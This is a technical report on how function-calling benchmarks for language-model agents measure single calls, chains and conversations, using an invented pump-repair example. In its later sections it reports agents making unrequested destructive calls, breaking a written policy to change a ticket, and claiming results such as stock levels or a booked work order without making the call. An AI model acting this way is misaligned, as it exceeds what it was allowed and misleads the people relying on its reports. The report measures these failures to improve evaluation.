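# Function-calling benchmarks for language-model agents: what they measure and how far they fit industrial work

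## Function calls, turns and chains

Function calling, or tool use, is how a large language model operates other software. The model writes a structured message, the *function call* (or tool call), which names a function and gives its arguments, and other software runs the function. With a suitable function, for example, a model can order a spare part instead of only describing how to order one. An agent is a system in which a model makes such calls to achieve a goal, and a function-calling benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and marking rules for measuring how well the model does this.

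In industrial work, one instruction often sets off a long series of interdependent operations. Many benchmarks test something else, such as one isolated call or a conversation with a customer. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the best models of the time excelled at single-turn calls, while memory, dynamic decision-making and long-horizon reasoning remained open problems.

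### The function-calling loop

What a model knows about a function comes from the *function schema*, a description of its name, purpose, parameters and their types. Here is a schema for a function that fetches past sensor readings in a factory, in the text format JSON:

```json
{
  "name": "get_sensor_history",
  "description": "Return past readings from one sensor on one machine.",
  "parameters": {
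    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "asset_id": {"type": "string", "description": "Machine number, e.g. P-204"},
      "sensor": {"type": "string", "enum": ["vibration", "temperature"]},
      "hours": {"type": "integer", "description": "How far back to read"}
    },
    "required": ["asset_id", "sensor", "hours"]
  }
}
```

And here is a call to it:

```json
{
  "call_id": "c2",
  "name": "get_sensor_history",
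  "arguments": {"asset_id": "P-204", "sensor": "vibration", "hours": 72}
}
```

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides the exchange around such a call into five stages:

1. The application sends the model the user's request and the schemas of the available functions.
2. The model answers with a call.
3. The application reads the name and arguments and runs its own code, in this case a query to the sensor database.
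4. The application sends the result back, with the `call_id` that ties it to the call and with the conversation so far.
5. The model writes its final answer, or it writes another call and the loop returns to stage 3.

One output may hold several calls, in which case the application returns several results.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model receives the schema and the result but not the code between them, so if neither gives the unit of the vibration readings, the model has to guess it. OpenAI's strict mode makes calls conform to their schemas, which prevents a missing argument or a word where a number belongs, but does not prevent a call that uses a valid machine number for the wrong pump.

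Many agents reach their functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. The agent's software sends a server the message `tools/list` to get its function schemas and `tools/call` to run a function. If the function fails, the result contains an error message that the model can use to correct the call. Under the MCP specification, servers may attach annotations about a function's behaviour, but clients are to distrust these annotations unless they trust the server. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. The July 2026 version keeps no session between calls, so the model has to do part of the record-keeping in a long job. For example, a server that opens a shopping basket returns an identifier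 for it, and the model must include that identifier in every later call.

### A pump alarm in twelve calls

This report uses one invented example from here on. A vibration alarm fires in a plant, and a maintenance planner writes to the agent: "Alarm A-7731 has gone off. Diagnose the fault, book the repair with the shutdown it needs, and tell the shift supervisor." The job takes twelve function calls, eight to read data and four to write it.

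| No. | Call | Purpose | Needs results of | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_alarm` | find the pump and sensor behind the alarm | (request only) | read |
| 2 | `get_sensor_history` | fetch three days of readings | 1 | read |
| 3 | `check_anomaly` | identify the vibration pattern | 2 | read |
| 4 | `get_failure_modes` | match the pattern to a fault and a part | 1, 3 | read |
| 5 | `get_manual_limits` | look up how much vibration the maker allows | 1 | read |
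| 6 | `check_stock` | locate the spare part | 4 | read |
| 7 | `find_technicians` | list qualified people and their free hours | 4 | read |
| 8 | `get_production_schedule` | see when the line can stop | 1 | read |
| 9 | `reserve_part` | set the part aside | 6 | write |
| 10 | `create_work_order` | assign the job, with a deadline and a time | 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 | write |
| 11 | `book_shutdown` | take the line out of production | 8, 10 | write, **hard to undo** |
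| 12 | `notify_supervisor` | send the plan to the supervisor | 10, 11 | write, **hard to undo** |

The longest path through the job, and the branches that rejoin it at the work order, look like this:

```
1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 6 → 9 → 10 → 11 → 12
1 → 5 → 10
1 → 8 → 10
4 → 7 → 10
```

A *chain* is a series of calls in which later calls depend on the results or effects of earlier ones. Its *dependency depth* is the number of calls on the longest path where each call needs the output of the one before. In this example, the depth is nine. An agent can save some time by sending calls 2, 5 and 8 together, and later 6 and 7, but it still has to wait for results eight times before it can send the last call. An early mistake can also affect later calls. If the agent miscopies the pump number from call 1, all the remaining calls may run without an error and book a repair for a healthy machine.

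The count of twelve calls depends partly on how programmers divide the work into functions. OpenAI advises developers to merge functions that always run in sequence, and a plant following this advice might combine the anomaly check with the sensor query. The same job would then take eleven calls with a depth of eight. A benchmark with chains of twenty calls may therefore require no more planning than one with chains of ten.

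The marks in the last column follow the classification in Kovalenko and Redchych's *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). They distinguish pure functions, which only compute from their arguments, from functions that read data, and writes that someone can correct later from *destructive calls*, which delete data, reach other people or move money. The anomaly check counts as a read here, though it would be pure if it worked only on the readings in its arguments. Writes are classified by their consequences, so sending an email is destructive because the recipient has read it, even though the call only adds an item to a mailbox. The part reservation and the work order are correctable because the planner can still release the part and amend the order, as long as the maintenance system has not already called out the technician. The shutdown and the message to the supervisor are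 destructive because other people act on them.

A second property of a call is whether running it twice changes the state more than running it once. A repeated `reserve_part` call, for example, reserves a second part. This matters when something goes wrong during a call and the agent tries again. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a finding by Li (2026) that frontier agents repeated a write in 56 to 74% of episodes in which the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

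Kovalenko and Redchych also require an agent to propose each destructive call and wait for the user to confirm it. Under their rule, the agent in the pump example would stop after call 10 until the planner wrote again. The planner has already approved the shutdown and the message by naming both in the instruction. A plant could instead install software that holds call 11 until a person releases it. Whether the job counts as one request or as a conversation therefore depends partly on where in the job the plant requires approval.

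### What a benchmark consists of

To turn the pump job into a benchmark, a tester needs requests, functions, an environment, a checker and a score. The requests would be many alarms with different faults. The functions would be the twelve above, probably with some *distractor functions* that the job does not need. The environment is the software that responds to the calls, such as a simulated maintenance system that starts each test with the same data. The checker determines whether each run succeeded, and the score summarizes these results.

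Published benchmarks differ greatly in their functions, environments and methods of judging success. *EffectWorld* (Kovalenko and Redchych) has a main test of 498 office tasks and 18 functions for contacts, calendar, mail and to-do lists. Its checker replays the agent's calls on a fresh copy of the data. A task passes only if the goal is met, the answer contains the required facts, nothing else has changed and the agent broke no safety rule. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) is broader, with 11,004 operations from public web services. Its environment returns a stored reply if it has one and otherwise has a language model invent one. Another language model judges success.

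Syntax-tree matching needs no environment, because it compares the written call with accepted answers without running it. A state-based check examines the data that the agent has left behind. Many benchmarks also contain a *reference trajectory*, a series of calls recorded as a correct solution. For the pump, a checker that required the exact order of the table would fail an agent that read the manual before the sensor history, although the job allows either order.

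The choice of score can affect how capable an agent appears as much as the choice of task. Each dialogue in *ToolTurns* contains three requests. The best agent resolved 69.6% of the requests but completed only 39.8% of the dialogues from beginning to end. Dialogue completion is the relevant measure for someone who needs the whole repair booked.

### Turns and steps

Here, a *turn* is one user message and everything the agent does before the next one. A *step* is one model output within a turn, together with the results of any calls in that output. If the agent makes one call at a time, the pump job is one turn of thirteen steps, twelve with calls and one with the closing report. The job is a *single-turn chain* because the agent must complete it from one request.

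Researchers use these words differently, and "multi-turn" has two common meanings. Gholami and colleagues use it to mean several user requests, and they state that successive calls for one instruction are not conversational turns. In *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025), tool calls likewise add steps rather than turns, and a turn ends when a person receives an answer and gives feedback. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CM2*, also start each turn with a user's message, but they count that message and every tool response as separate steps, which would give the pump job 26 steps.

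The other meaning is several rounds between the model and its tools without further input from the user. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) defines a turn as one round of reasoning, tool call and tool response, and a single instruction can lead to as many as 50 turns. By that definition, the pump job has thirteen turns. *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (Cho, Jeong and Park, 2026) counts every user, assistant and tool message as a turn, so the same run has 26. In *ClawMark* (2026), a benchmark of office work over several days, a turn is a whole simulated working day.

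A "multi-turn" score may thus come from the kind of chain an industrial user cares about, or from a chat in which no request needs more than two calls. The quickest way to tell which is to open a sample task and count the user's messages. From here on, a *multi-turn benchmark* is one in which the user sends several messages during a task.

### Chains written in advance and chains built from results

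A model can write a whole chain of calls before any of them runs, or it can make one call, read the result and then choose the next call.

A model that writes its calls in advance needs a way to refer to results that do not yet exist. *NESTFUL* (2024), a benchmark of more than 1,800 nested call sequences, gives each call a variable name that later calls can use in their arguments. In the pump job, call 2 would fetch the history of "the machine number in result 1". *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) treats such a sequence as a graph. In its example, two independent calls can run in parallel, a third needs both outputs, and a fourth needs the output of the third. A model can choose every function correctly and still fail by referring to the wrong earlier result.

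Commercial systems allow more than fixed references. With OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the model writes a JavaScript program that makes the calls and can contain loops and conditions. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* also runs calls from code, without returning to the model after each one. OpenAI recommends programs for dependent calls with predictable data flow, and direct calls where each result needs fresh judgement. It also recommends direct calls by default for writes and for actions that need approval. The first three pump calls would suit a program well, but the last four would not.

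Kovalenko and Redchych compared writing several dependent calls at once with making one call per step on the same tasks. After training on their data, the small open model Qwen3-4B solved 99.4% of familiar tasks when it could write several calls at once and 100% when it made one call per step. Writing several at once took 25% fewer steps. The similar success rates are weak evidence about chains of twelve calls, because the shortest solutions to these tasks averaged only 2.11 calls and the model never used a reference before the training.

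Longer chains are more likely to produce a result that the model's plan does not cover. If `check_stock` finds no bearing, for example, a fixed list of calls still tries to reserve one, and a program handles the case only if it contains a branch for it. An agent that chooses each call after seeing earlier results can look for a substitute part, although it also has more intermediate data to track. A score for calls planned in advance should not be used to judge calls chosen step by step, or vice versa.

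### Understanding, planning and executing

The pump job can fail because the agent misunderstands the request, plans badly or executes the plan badly. An agent that orders a new pump has misunderstood "book the repair", while one that books the shutdown before checking the production schedule has planned badly. Understanding comes first, because a good plan for the wrong job is useless. Other software runs the functions, so execution here covers only the model's part, which is to fill in the right values, read the results and handle errors. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent research, similarly divides tool use into planning and execution, and counts the timing and order of calls as planning.

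Bad planning and bad execution are easy to confuse. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for judging an agent's goals, plans and actions, tells evaluators to examine the plan first because execution errors often start there. For example, a wrong part number in call 9 looks like an error in one argument, but the agent may have skipped call 4 and guessed the fault. The framework also treats a call that an agent prepares but never sends as a complete omission. If an agent drafts a work order and reports it as booked without sending the call, nothing has changed in the maintenance system.

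*MobilePA-Bench* (2026), a test of planning agents on mobile phones, found that strong performance in one type of tool use did not imply consistent performance in others, which is some evidence that these abilities are distinct. It scored argument filling and dependency planning separately, and every model in its detailed comparison scored below 80% on both. Separate scores are useful because the remedies differ. Clearer schemas may correct wrong arguments, while a standard operating procedure (the written steps and decision rules that an organisation requires for a job) can supply a plan that the model would otherwise have to work out.

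## Checking single calls: the right function, the right arguments, or no call

The pump agent must write each of the twelve calls correctly to finish its job. The usual test of this ability is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which Patil and colleagues describe as the de facto standard. In a single-turn BFCL item, the model receives one request and some function schemas, and it answers with one or more calls or with none. It never sees the result of a call. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running version 4 of the benchmark, lists 5,106 items, of which 3,641 are single-turn. The others test conversations, memory and web search.

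### Categories and authors

The single-turn items that need a call fall into four categories. *Granite Code Models* (2024) explains that these differ in how many functions the model can choose from and how many it has to call. In a fifth category, none of the functions offered is suitable, so the right answer contains no call. The counts come from EvalScope.

| Category | Functions offered | Calls needed | Expert-written items | User-contributed items |
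|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | one | one | 550 | 258 |
| Multiple | several | one | 200 | 1,053 |
| Parallel | one | several | 200 | 16 |
| Parallel multiple | several | several | 200 | 24 |
| Irrelevance | none that fits | none | 240 | 884 |

A further 16 user-contributed items, labelled "relevance", test whether the model makes a call at all.

A request for the vibration history of pump P-204 would be a simple item if `get_sensor_history` were the only function available, and a multiple item if the model had all twelve functions to choose from. A request for both vibration and temperature histories would be parallel, because the model has to call the same function twice. A request for the pump's vibration limits and the line's production schedule would be parallel multiple.

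None of these categories tests a chain of calls. In the "multiple" category, each item offers several functions but needs only one call. The name is misleading, and NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluation Type*, another guide to running the benchmark, wrongly describes the category as several calls in sequence.

BFCL calls its expert-written items "non-live" and its user-contributed items "live". According to Salesforce, hobbyists and companies supplied the functions and prompts of the live set. "Live" describes where the items came from, and the checker does not run any live service to mark them. The contributed prompts are much more varied. In the multiple category, the longest contributed prompt has 4,828 characters, compared with 229 for the longest expert-written one. A plant's own requests, with pasted alarm logs and half-relevant remarks, probably look more like the contributed prompts.

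Two of the user-contributed categories are too small to be useful. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) reports 43.75% on live parallel items, which is 7 out of 16. One more correct answer would have added over six points.

### Matching a call without running it

BFCL marks most of these items by syntax-tree matching. A syntax tree is a representation of code that separates its parts, such as a function's name and each of its arguments. Patil and colleagues check this structure instead of running the functions, which lets the benchmark cover thousands of functions without a working copy of each. The procedure has five steps:

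1. Parse the model's output into function names and arguments. Output that does not parse fails.
2. Compare the function name with the one in the answer key.
3. Check that every required parameter is present and that each value has the type given in the schema.
4. Compare each value with the list of accepted values for that parameter.
5. If the item needs several calls, pair each expected call with a different call in the output, in any order. A missing or extra call fails the item.

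A call receives no partial credit. *UniACE* (2026), which restates BFCL's rules as instructions for a language model acting as judge, requires the function name to match exactly, including capitalization.

Suppose a planner asks for "at least three days of vibration readings for pump P-204", and the author of the test writes this answer key:

```json
{
  "get_sensor_history": {
    "asset_id": ["P-204"],
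    "sensor": ["vibration"],
    "hours": [72]
  }
}
```

Four models choose the right function, pump and sensor but send different values for `hours`:

| Value of `hours` | Verdict | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|
| `72` | pass | yes |
| `"72"` | fail at step 3, text instead of a number | yes, the schema requires a whole number |
| `3` | fail at step 4 | yes, the model confused days with hours |
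| `96` | fail at step 4 | no, four days of readings satisfy the request |

The author could add 96 to the list, but every whole number of hours from 72 upwards satisfies "at least three days", so no list can include them all. An easy remedy is to reword the request so that only one value is right. This makes the marking reliable, but the requests become tidier than those people write at work.

Free text is harder still to check, because the message in `notify_supervisor` could have thousands of acceptable wordings. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark of function calls in conversations, uses soft scoring, in which a second model, AlignScore, rates how well the text in the call agrees with the reference. This accepts paraphrases, but it might also give a high score to a message that gets only the hour of the shutdown wrong.

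Answer keys can also be plain wrong. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) lists 31 bad keys in BFCL's multi-turn part.

Syntax-tree matching shows which part of a call went wrong. *ACEBench* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses it for part of its 2,000 items in Chinese and English, with a list of accepted answers where several are valid. In the three model families whose errors the paper classifies, wrong values caused 60 to 66% of the failures, wrong function names 1 to 5%, and wrong types 1 to 3%. Most of the models date from 2024, so the error rates are out of date, but the predominance of wrong values matters for the pump. A wrong name or type usually produces an error message, whereas a wrong value of the right type, such as a miscopied pump number, may go unnoticed.

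### Running the call instead

The alternative is to run the call and check the result. BFCL used to do this for part of its expert-written set, according to *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024). In an example from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of the benchmark for another testing framework, the model must answer a question about a game by calling a function that computes binomial probabilities. Running the call works well here because the function always returns the same number for the same arguments.

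If a benchmark runs the call and checks the result, any wording of the arguments that produces the right result passes. For example, if the sensor database ignores capital letters, `p-204` returns the same readings as `P-204`. Running the call also exposes a machine number that does not exist, which a text comparison catches only if the answer key excludes that number. The 96-hour call could still fail, because a test that requires identical outputs would reject the 24 extra hours of readings.

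Live services make such tests unreliable. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) found BFCL's category of web-service calls brittle because services were sometimes unavailable and limited the number of calls. A model could lose marks for a server failure. NVIDIA notes that testers also needed access keys for the outside services. EvalScope's list of categories for BFCL version 4 no longer includes an executable single-turn category, so current single-turn scores are based on matching text.

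Four of the twelve pump calls could not be tested live. A live test of `book_shutdown`, for example, would take a production line out of service just to check whether a model can fill in the call. Testing writes by execution therefore requires a simulated environment.

### When no call is right

A model that called a function in reply to every request could do well in the first four BFCL categories but cause a lot of trouble in a plant. The 1,124 irrelevance items, almost a third of the single-turn set, test for this. In one that EvalScope prints, the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5, but the only available function computes body mass index, so the model passes if it makes no call.

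Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, criticise these items because the available functions are often obviously unrelated to the request, and because the checker looks only at whether the model made a call, not at what it did instead. If the pump agent had no `check_stock` function but said the bearing was in stock anyway, it would pass because it made no call.

Ross and colleagues' own benchmark has 3,652 multiple-choice items with four kinds of answer: call a function, ask the user for missing information, say that the available functions cannot do the job, or answer directly. Every question needs a tool, so a direct answer is always made up. To write the items, they had a language model alter user-contributed BFCL requests. For some, the model wrote a related question that the function could not answer. For others, it removed one required piece of information. The resulting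 mismatches are much subtler than offering a body mass index function for a question about a triangle. A comparable item for the pump would offer a function that returns the production schedule and ask for the maintenance schedule.

None of the eight openly available models tested chose correctly more than 51% of the time. These 2025 results are dated, but they show that writing calls and withholding them are separate skills. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 68.3% of BFCL's user-contributed calls correctly but got only 36.5% of the irrelevance items right. In the items that offered no function at all, it still chose to make a call 57% of the time.

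Teaching a model when not to call a function can also make its calls less accurate. When Ross and colleagues added their examples to the ordinary training of a 4-billion-parameter model, its share of correct choices rose from 47.8% to 67.8%, but its accuracy on user-contributed BFCL calls fell from 57.9% to 51.7%. They largely avoided this loss by training on pairs of better and worse answers instead. With that method, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 70.0% on their test and kept its accuracy on BFCL calls.

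ACEBench includes faulty requests, which omit a required value, contain a value in the wrong format, or ask for something the functions cannot do. The model has to point out the problem rather than simply make no call. For example, if a planner types alarm number "A-77E1" instead of "A-7731", the model should reply that the number is malformed. The best model in the comparison, GPT-4o, handled 93.0% of the faulty requests correctly. Watt-Tool-8B, a model specialised in function calling, scored 75.6% on ordinary requests and 6.0% on faulty ones, mostly because it did not notice the fault. Chen and colleagues attribute this to narrow training. Again the models are old, but a buyer of a specialised model today should still ask for the two scores separately.

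In a single-turn chain, the agent has nobody to ask. If information is missing, it should complete any read operations it can do safely, make no writes that depend on the missing value, and report what it needs. A test that counts a follow-up question as the right answer measures only part of this behavior.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and call a function it doesn't need. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tests for this with 2,700 tasks at three levels of difficulty. A model can usually solve the easy tasks without a tool, so calls there tend to be wasted, but it can rarely solve the hard ones without one. For the pump, unnecessary reads are the lesser worry, because a wasted query does little harm while a vibration limit recalled from memory may be wrong.

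Models may still differ in how well they judge when to call a function, but the evidence is weak. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, revised its index of models that choose between fixed options. It removed one test as saturated and kept When2Call, but cut When2Call's weight from 25% to 10%.

### Notation, instructions and hosts

A model's score also depends on how the tester writes the schemas. JSON uses many brackets and quotation marks, which cost money because providers charge by the token, the unit of text that a model processes. *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) tests two more compact notations, TOON and TRON, on five configurations of open models. In one experiment, the models read the schemas and results in the new notation but still wrote their calls in JSON. Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy on BFCL's expert-written items fell from 89% with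 JSON to 53% with TOON, but the same change raised its score on another benchmark by 13 points. When the models had to write their calls in TOON as well, most could no longer produce parallel calls reliably.

The wording of the instructions also matters, though less. When Chen and colleagues cut their standard prompt to little more than keywords, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on ordinary English items dropped from 56.3% to 47.5%. BFCL added a format-sensitivity test in version 4, according to Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the page for its official software. The test result does not count towards the overall score, so readers have to look for it separately.

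The same model, given the same prompt, can produce different calls depending on which company hosts it. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 hosted versions of six open models with reference copies that Artificial Analysis ran itself. One of its three tests uses 500 BFCL tasks, including multi-turn ones. On these tasks, the reference copy of Muse Spark Open scored 59.1%, while the versions on two hosts that returned text values, such as booking numbers, as numbers scored 49.9% and 50.7%. Hosts of GLM-5.3 that dropped arguments, corrupted parameter names or returned structured arguments as text lost about six points each.

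Such a fault would be easy to miss in a plant. A part number like "004821" would lose its leading zeros on the way to `reserve_part`, and someone reading the logs would probably think the model had made a mistake. A plant should therefore test the hosted version it will use, with its own schemas and prompt.

### How close single calls are to saturation

In a May 2026 result, Mistral-Small-24B scored 89% on expert-written single calls with JSON. It is a fairly small open model, much weaker than the strongest systems, so the best models probably have little room left to improve on these items.

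Older scores show how quickly this happened. In spring 2024, Granite-34B-Code-Base, a general programming model, scored 57.12% on BFCL. By June, the smaller Granite-20B-FunctionCalling, which IBM had trained for function calling, had reached 84.71%. Both are overall scores on an early version of the benchmark that included executed calls, so they are only roughly comparable with the 89%.

User-contributed items were harder, at least until recently. The Bielik models of 2025 scored between 70 and 77% on the simple and multiple items, and the best model in Ross and colleagues' comparison got 74.7% of the calls right. Stronger current models probably score much higher.

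Lower reported scores often come from broader tests. Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry *BFCL* lists the benchmark as not saturated, but the entry covers 4,133 items, including conversations. The scores of 50 to 59% in the comparison of hosts also include multi-turn tasks. Neither result is evidence that models get half of their single calls wrong.

Small differences between high scores mean little, because some of the remaining failures are likely to be valid answers missing from the answer key, like the request for 96 hours of readings. A model that gains two points may have become better at calling functions, or just better at choosing the values that test authors expect.

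### What a high score means for the pump job

A model with a high single-call score can probably pick `get_sensor_history` out of the twelve functions, fill in all three parameters and send the hours as a number. A low score is a good reason to reject a model before building a more expensive test.

A small error rate per call adds up over twelve calls. If a model got each call right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete about 89% of the jobs without a mistake (0.99^12 ≈ 0.89). At 89% per call, it would complete about 25%. The real figures could be higher or lower. Errors tend to cluster in the difficult calls, and an agent that receives an error message may correct itself, which a single-turn item does not allow.

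The larger gap is in the source of the argument values, which a typical single-turn item states in the request. In the pump job this is true only of call 1, because the alarm number is the only value in the planner's message that a function could use. Every other call needs values from earlier results, and the model could copy an old reading or the wrong technician's name into a well-formed call.

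Reasons not to call can also arise partway through a job, as when `check_stock` shows no bearing to reserve. In an irrelevance item the mismatch is visible from the start, but the pump agent has to notice it six calls into the job, in a result that a single-turn test would not include.

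## Checking conversations: final states and simulated users

Unlike a single-call test, a conversation test runs the calls on simulated services, returns the results to the model and then sends further user messages. Its designers must decide how to score a series of calls when more than one series may be right, and who or what will play the user.

### BFCL's multi-turn test

The multi-turn part of BFCL has 200 conversations, each in four versions. Its eight simulated services offer 128 functions and cover files, private messages, social media posts, support tickets, share trading, travel, a car's controls and arithmetic. The user's messages are all fixed in advance, and each turn has a reference trajectory. *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examines the checker's code and data, and counts 734 turns with 1,142 reference calls in the base version, or about one and a half calls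 per turn.

The other three versions alter the same conversations:

- **Missing function:** the test withholds a function that the request needs and supplies it one turn later. Until then the model should make no call.
- **Missing parameter:** the user leaves out a value that the function needs and gives it in the next message.
- **Long context:** the services contain large amounts of irrelevant data, so the model has much more to read.

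The checker marks each turn in four steps:

1. It extracts the calls from the model's output and silently drops any output it cannot parse.
2. It runs these calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. Both copies start with the same data.
3. It compares the public state of the two copies. If any value differs, the turn fails.
4. It looks for every result of the reference calls among the results the model has received so far, in any order. If one is missing, the turn fails.

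A turn also fails if the reference contains a call and the model made none. The conversation passes only if every turn does.

Step 4 is needed for requests that only read data. If a planner asks how much vibration the maker allows, the data ends up the same whether the agent looks up the limit or guesses, and only the result of `get_manual_limits` shows which it did. But the results have to be identical, so the 96-hour query from the single-call example would fail here too.

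Suppose the pump job were a BFCL conversation, and the last user message were "Now book the shutdown of line 3 for 14:00 and send the supervisor the text 'Line 3 stops at 14:00'." The reference makes two calls. These are the verdicts on five agents:

| What the agent does | Verdict |
|---|---|
| makes the two reference calls | pass |
| reads the production schedule four more times, then makes the two calls | pass |
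| books line 2 by mistake, cancels, then makes the two calls | pass, if cancelling restores the old data |
| sends the message twice | fail, because the supervisor's inbox differs |
| asks "Shall I stop line 3 at 14:00?" and waits | fail |

The planner in this example dictates the message word for word. This is necessary when a checker compares stored data, because a message worded differently would not match the expected inbox contents. Kovalenko and Redchych note that BFCL's users state every value in the request, which few planners would do.

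### What the final state does not reveal

Kovalenko and Redchych list three weaknesses of this checker. It does not penalize extra calls as long as the public state comes out right, so an agent may delete a file and recreate it, or read the same inbox four times. The code contains a check on the order of calls, but it is switched off. The comparison also ignores private values such as the file system's current directory, so an agent that moves to the wrong directory is not penalized unless a later call exposes the mistake.

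The third weakness is that the user never answers. If the model asks a question and waits, this counts as a turn without a call, and the model fails if the reference solution has a call there. Only 3 of the 734 base turns have no call in the reference solution. In 322 of the 734, the reference solution includes a destructive action, such as deleting a file, posting a message or placing an order, without a request for confirmation first. The two "missing" versions each add 200 turns in which the model should make no call, but these test whether it asks for information, not whether it asks for permission.

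This affects what developers get from tuning a model to the benchmark. In earlier work, Kovalenko and Redchych trained models to confirm before destructive calls, which lowered the models' scores on BFCL's multi-turn tasks by about 1.5 points. The same models made two to four times as many extra writes, which the score did not reflect.

To count such calls, they first had to establish what each of the 128 functions does, since none of the descriptions mentions that a function deletes, sends or pays. They ran every function in BFCL's simulators from many states and compared the data before and after. Forty-nine functions changed the data, and 16 of those changed it again when the call was repeated. Deciding which writes are destructive takes judgement, so two people and two language models labelled the functions independently. The final list of 24 destructive functions includes every one that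 any of the four marked. The four labellers disagreed about cases such as overwriting a file, filing a support ticket and pressing a brake pedal.

Their scorer then replays a logged run call by call. A conversation passes the effect-aware score if it passes BFCL's checker, contains no destructive call beyond those in the reference, and never repeats a write that has a further effect the second time. These are the results for five of the thirteen models, in per cent:

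| Model | Base, official | Base, effect-aware | Four versions, official | Four versions, effect-aware | Unrequested destructive calls, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0 | 62.5 | 70.1 | 53.6 | 48 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5 | 68.5 | 58.1 | 48.4 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5 | 69.0 | 64.9 | 59.1 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0 | 54.5 | 49.1 | 43.9 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 46.5 | 41.4 | 36.1 | 30 |

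The order of the eleven open models hardly changes (the rank correlation on the base version is 0.98), so someone who only wants to rank small open models can keep using the official score. But the order of the two leaders reverses in all four versions. Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small open model trained for function calling, beats Claude Sonnet 5.5 under the official score and loses to it under the effect-aware score.

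When a function was missing, several models called a destructive one instead of reporting the gap, which is the most worrying behaviour for a plant. Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 104 unrequested destructive calls in the missing-function version, and Granite-3.2-8B made 118 while completing 1% of the conversations. A pump agent without `check_stock` might try to reserve a part to find out whether it is in stock.

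The count of unrequested calls depends on the reference. If the reference moves a file and an agent instead copies it and deletes the original, the deletion counts as unrequested, even though the user gets what they wanted. The count also depends on which calls are labelled destructive. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 unrequested destructive calls over the four versions by one annotator's labels and 201 by the final list. The ranking was nearly the same under every set of labels. All eleven open models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the $100 budget for commercial models did not cover the largest Claude models, so the strongest current agents may behave differently.

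Extra calls also cost money, because the model processes the whole conversation again at every step. Steps consisting only of extra calls used 2 to 28% of the open models' input tokens on the base version.

### Effect hints and a user who answers

Kovalenko and Redchych tested an obvious remedy, telling the model what each function does, and found no measurable effect. They added the labels from MCP's annotations (read-only, destructive, safe to repeat) to the function descriptions for eight models. The largest change in mean accuracy was 1.9 points, which is within the noise, and unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five. The prompt did not include an instruction to use the labels, so whether one would help is untested. A plant should not expect the labels alone to make an agent careful.

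The other remedy is a user who replies. Kovalenko and Redchych wrote a deterministic one that follows fixed rules:

- If the model proposes a destructive action that the reference also takes in that turn, the user says yes.
- If it proposes only destructive actions that the reference does not take, the user says no and repeats the request.
- If it asks for clarification, the user repeats the request once.
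- If the turn should contain no call, the user does not reply, and the next scripted message follows as usual.

Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 4.4 points on average. Of the 101 conversations in which it received an answer, 29 passed, compared with 11 of the same conversations with the silent user. The two xLAM models and Hammer2.1-7B almost never asked anything and did not improve. Qwen3-8B received 122 answers but did not improve either. The user said yes to Qwen3-8B 38 times, but it made the approved call only 11 of those times.

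Haiku's gain came from clarifying questions. Hardly any model asked for permission before a destructive call. Of the 712 conversations that require such a call, no model completed more than 6 with every one confirmed. This counts less against the models because BFCL's users, like the pump planner, ask for the destructive action outright, and the models have no instructions to confirm it. A plant that wants a confirmation step therefore has to require it explicitly.

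### The τ-bench family

τ-bench takes a different approach to the user. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched it in 2024. A language model plays a customer and follows a private instruction that says what the customer wants. The agent never sees this instruction, but it has a written policy that the customer does not see. It talks to the customer, calls functions on a simulated company database and tries to satisfy the customer within the policy. At the end, the checker compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. The original benchmark has 115 tasks in a shop and 50 at an airline.

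These tasks are hard because of the policy. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a customer asks to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbids. One agent changes it anyway and charges $100. Another follows the rule but cancels the booking, although the customer would have preferred to keep it. The agent should explain the rule and ask the customer what to do. A plant has similar rules, such as a ban on stopping a line during a delivery run, and an agent can break them with technically perfect calls.

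The simulated customer can answer questions, so an agent no longer fails for asking before it acts. Cuadron and colleagues tested a safeguard that makes the agent describe each write to the customer and wait for approval. It raised Qwen3-Thinking-235B's success rate on a corrected version of the airline tasks from 58.0% to 68.7%, and to 78.7% with added reminders of the policy. Part of the gain may come from the customer's private instruction, since each request for approval gives the agent another hint about what the customer wants. On the corrected shop tasks, the full safeguard slightly lowered Claude Sonnet 4's success rate, from 82.3% to 81.0%.

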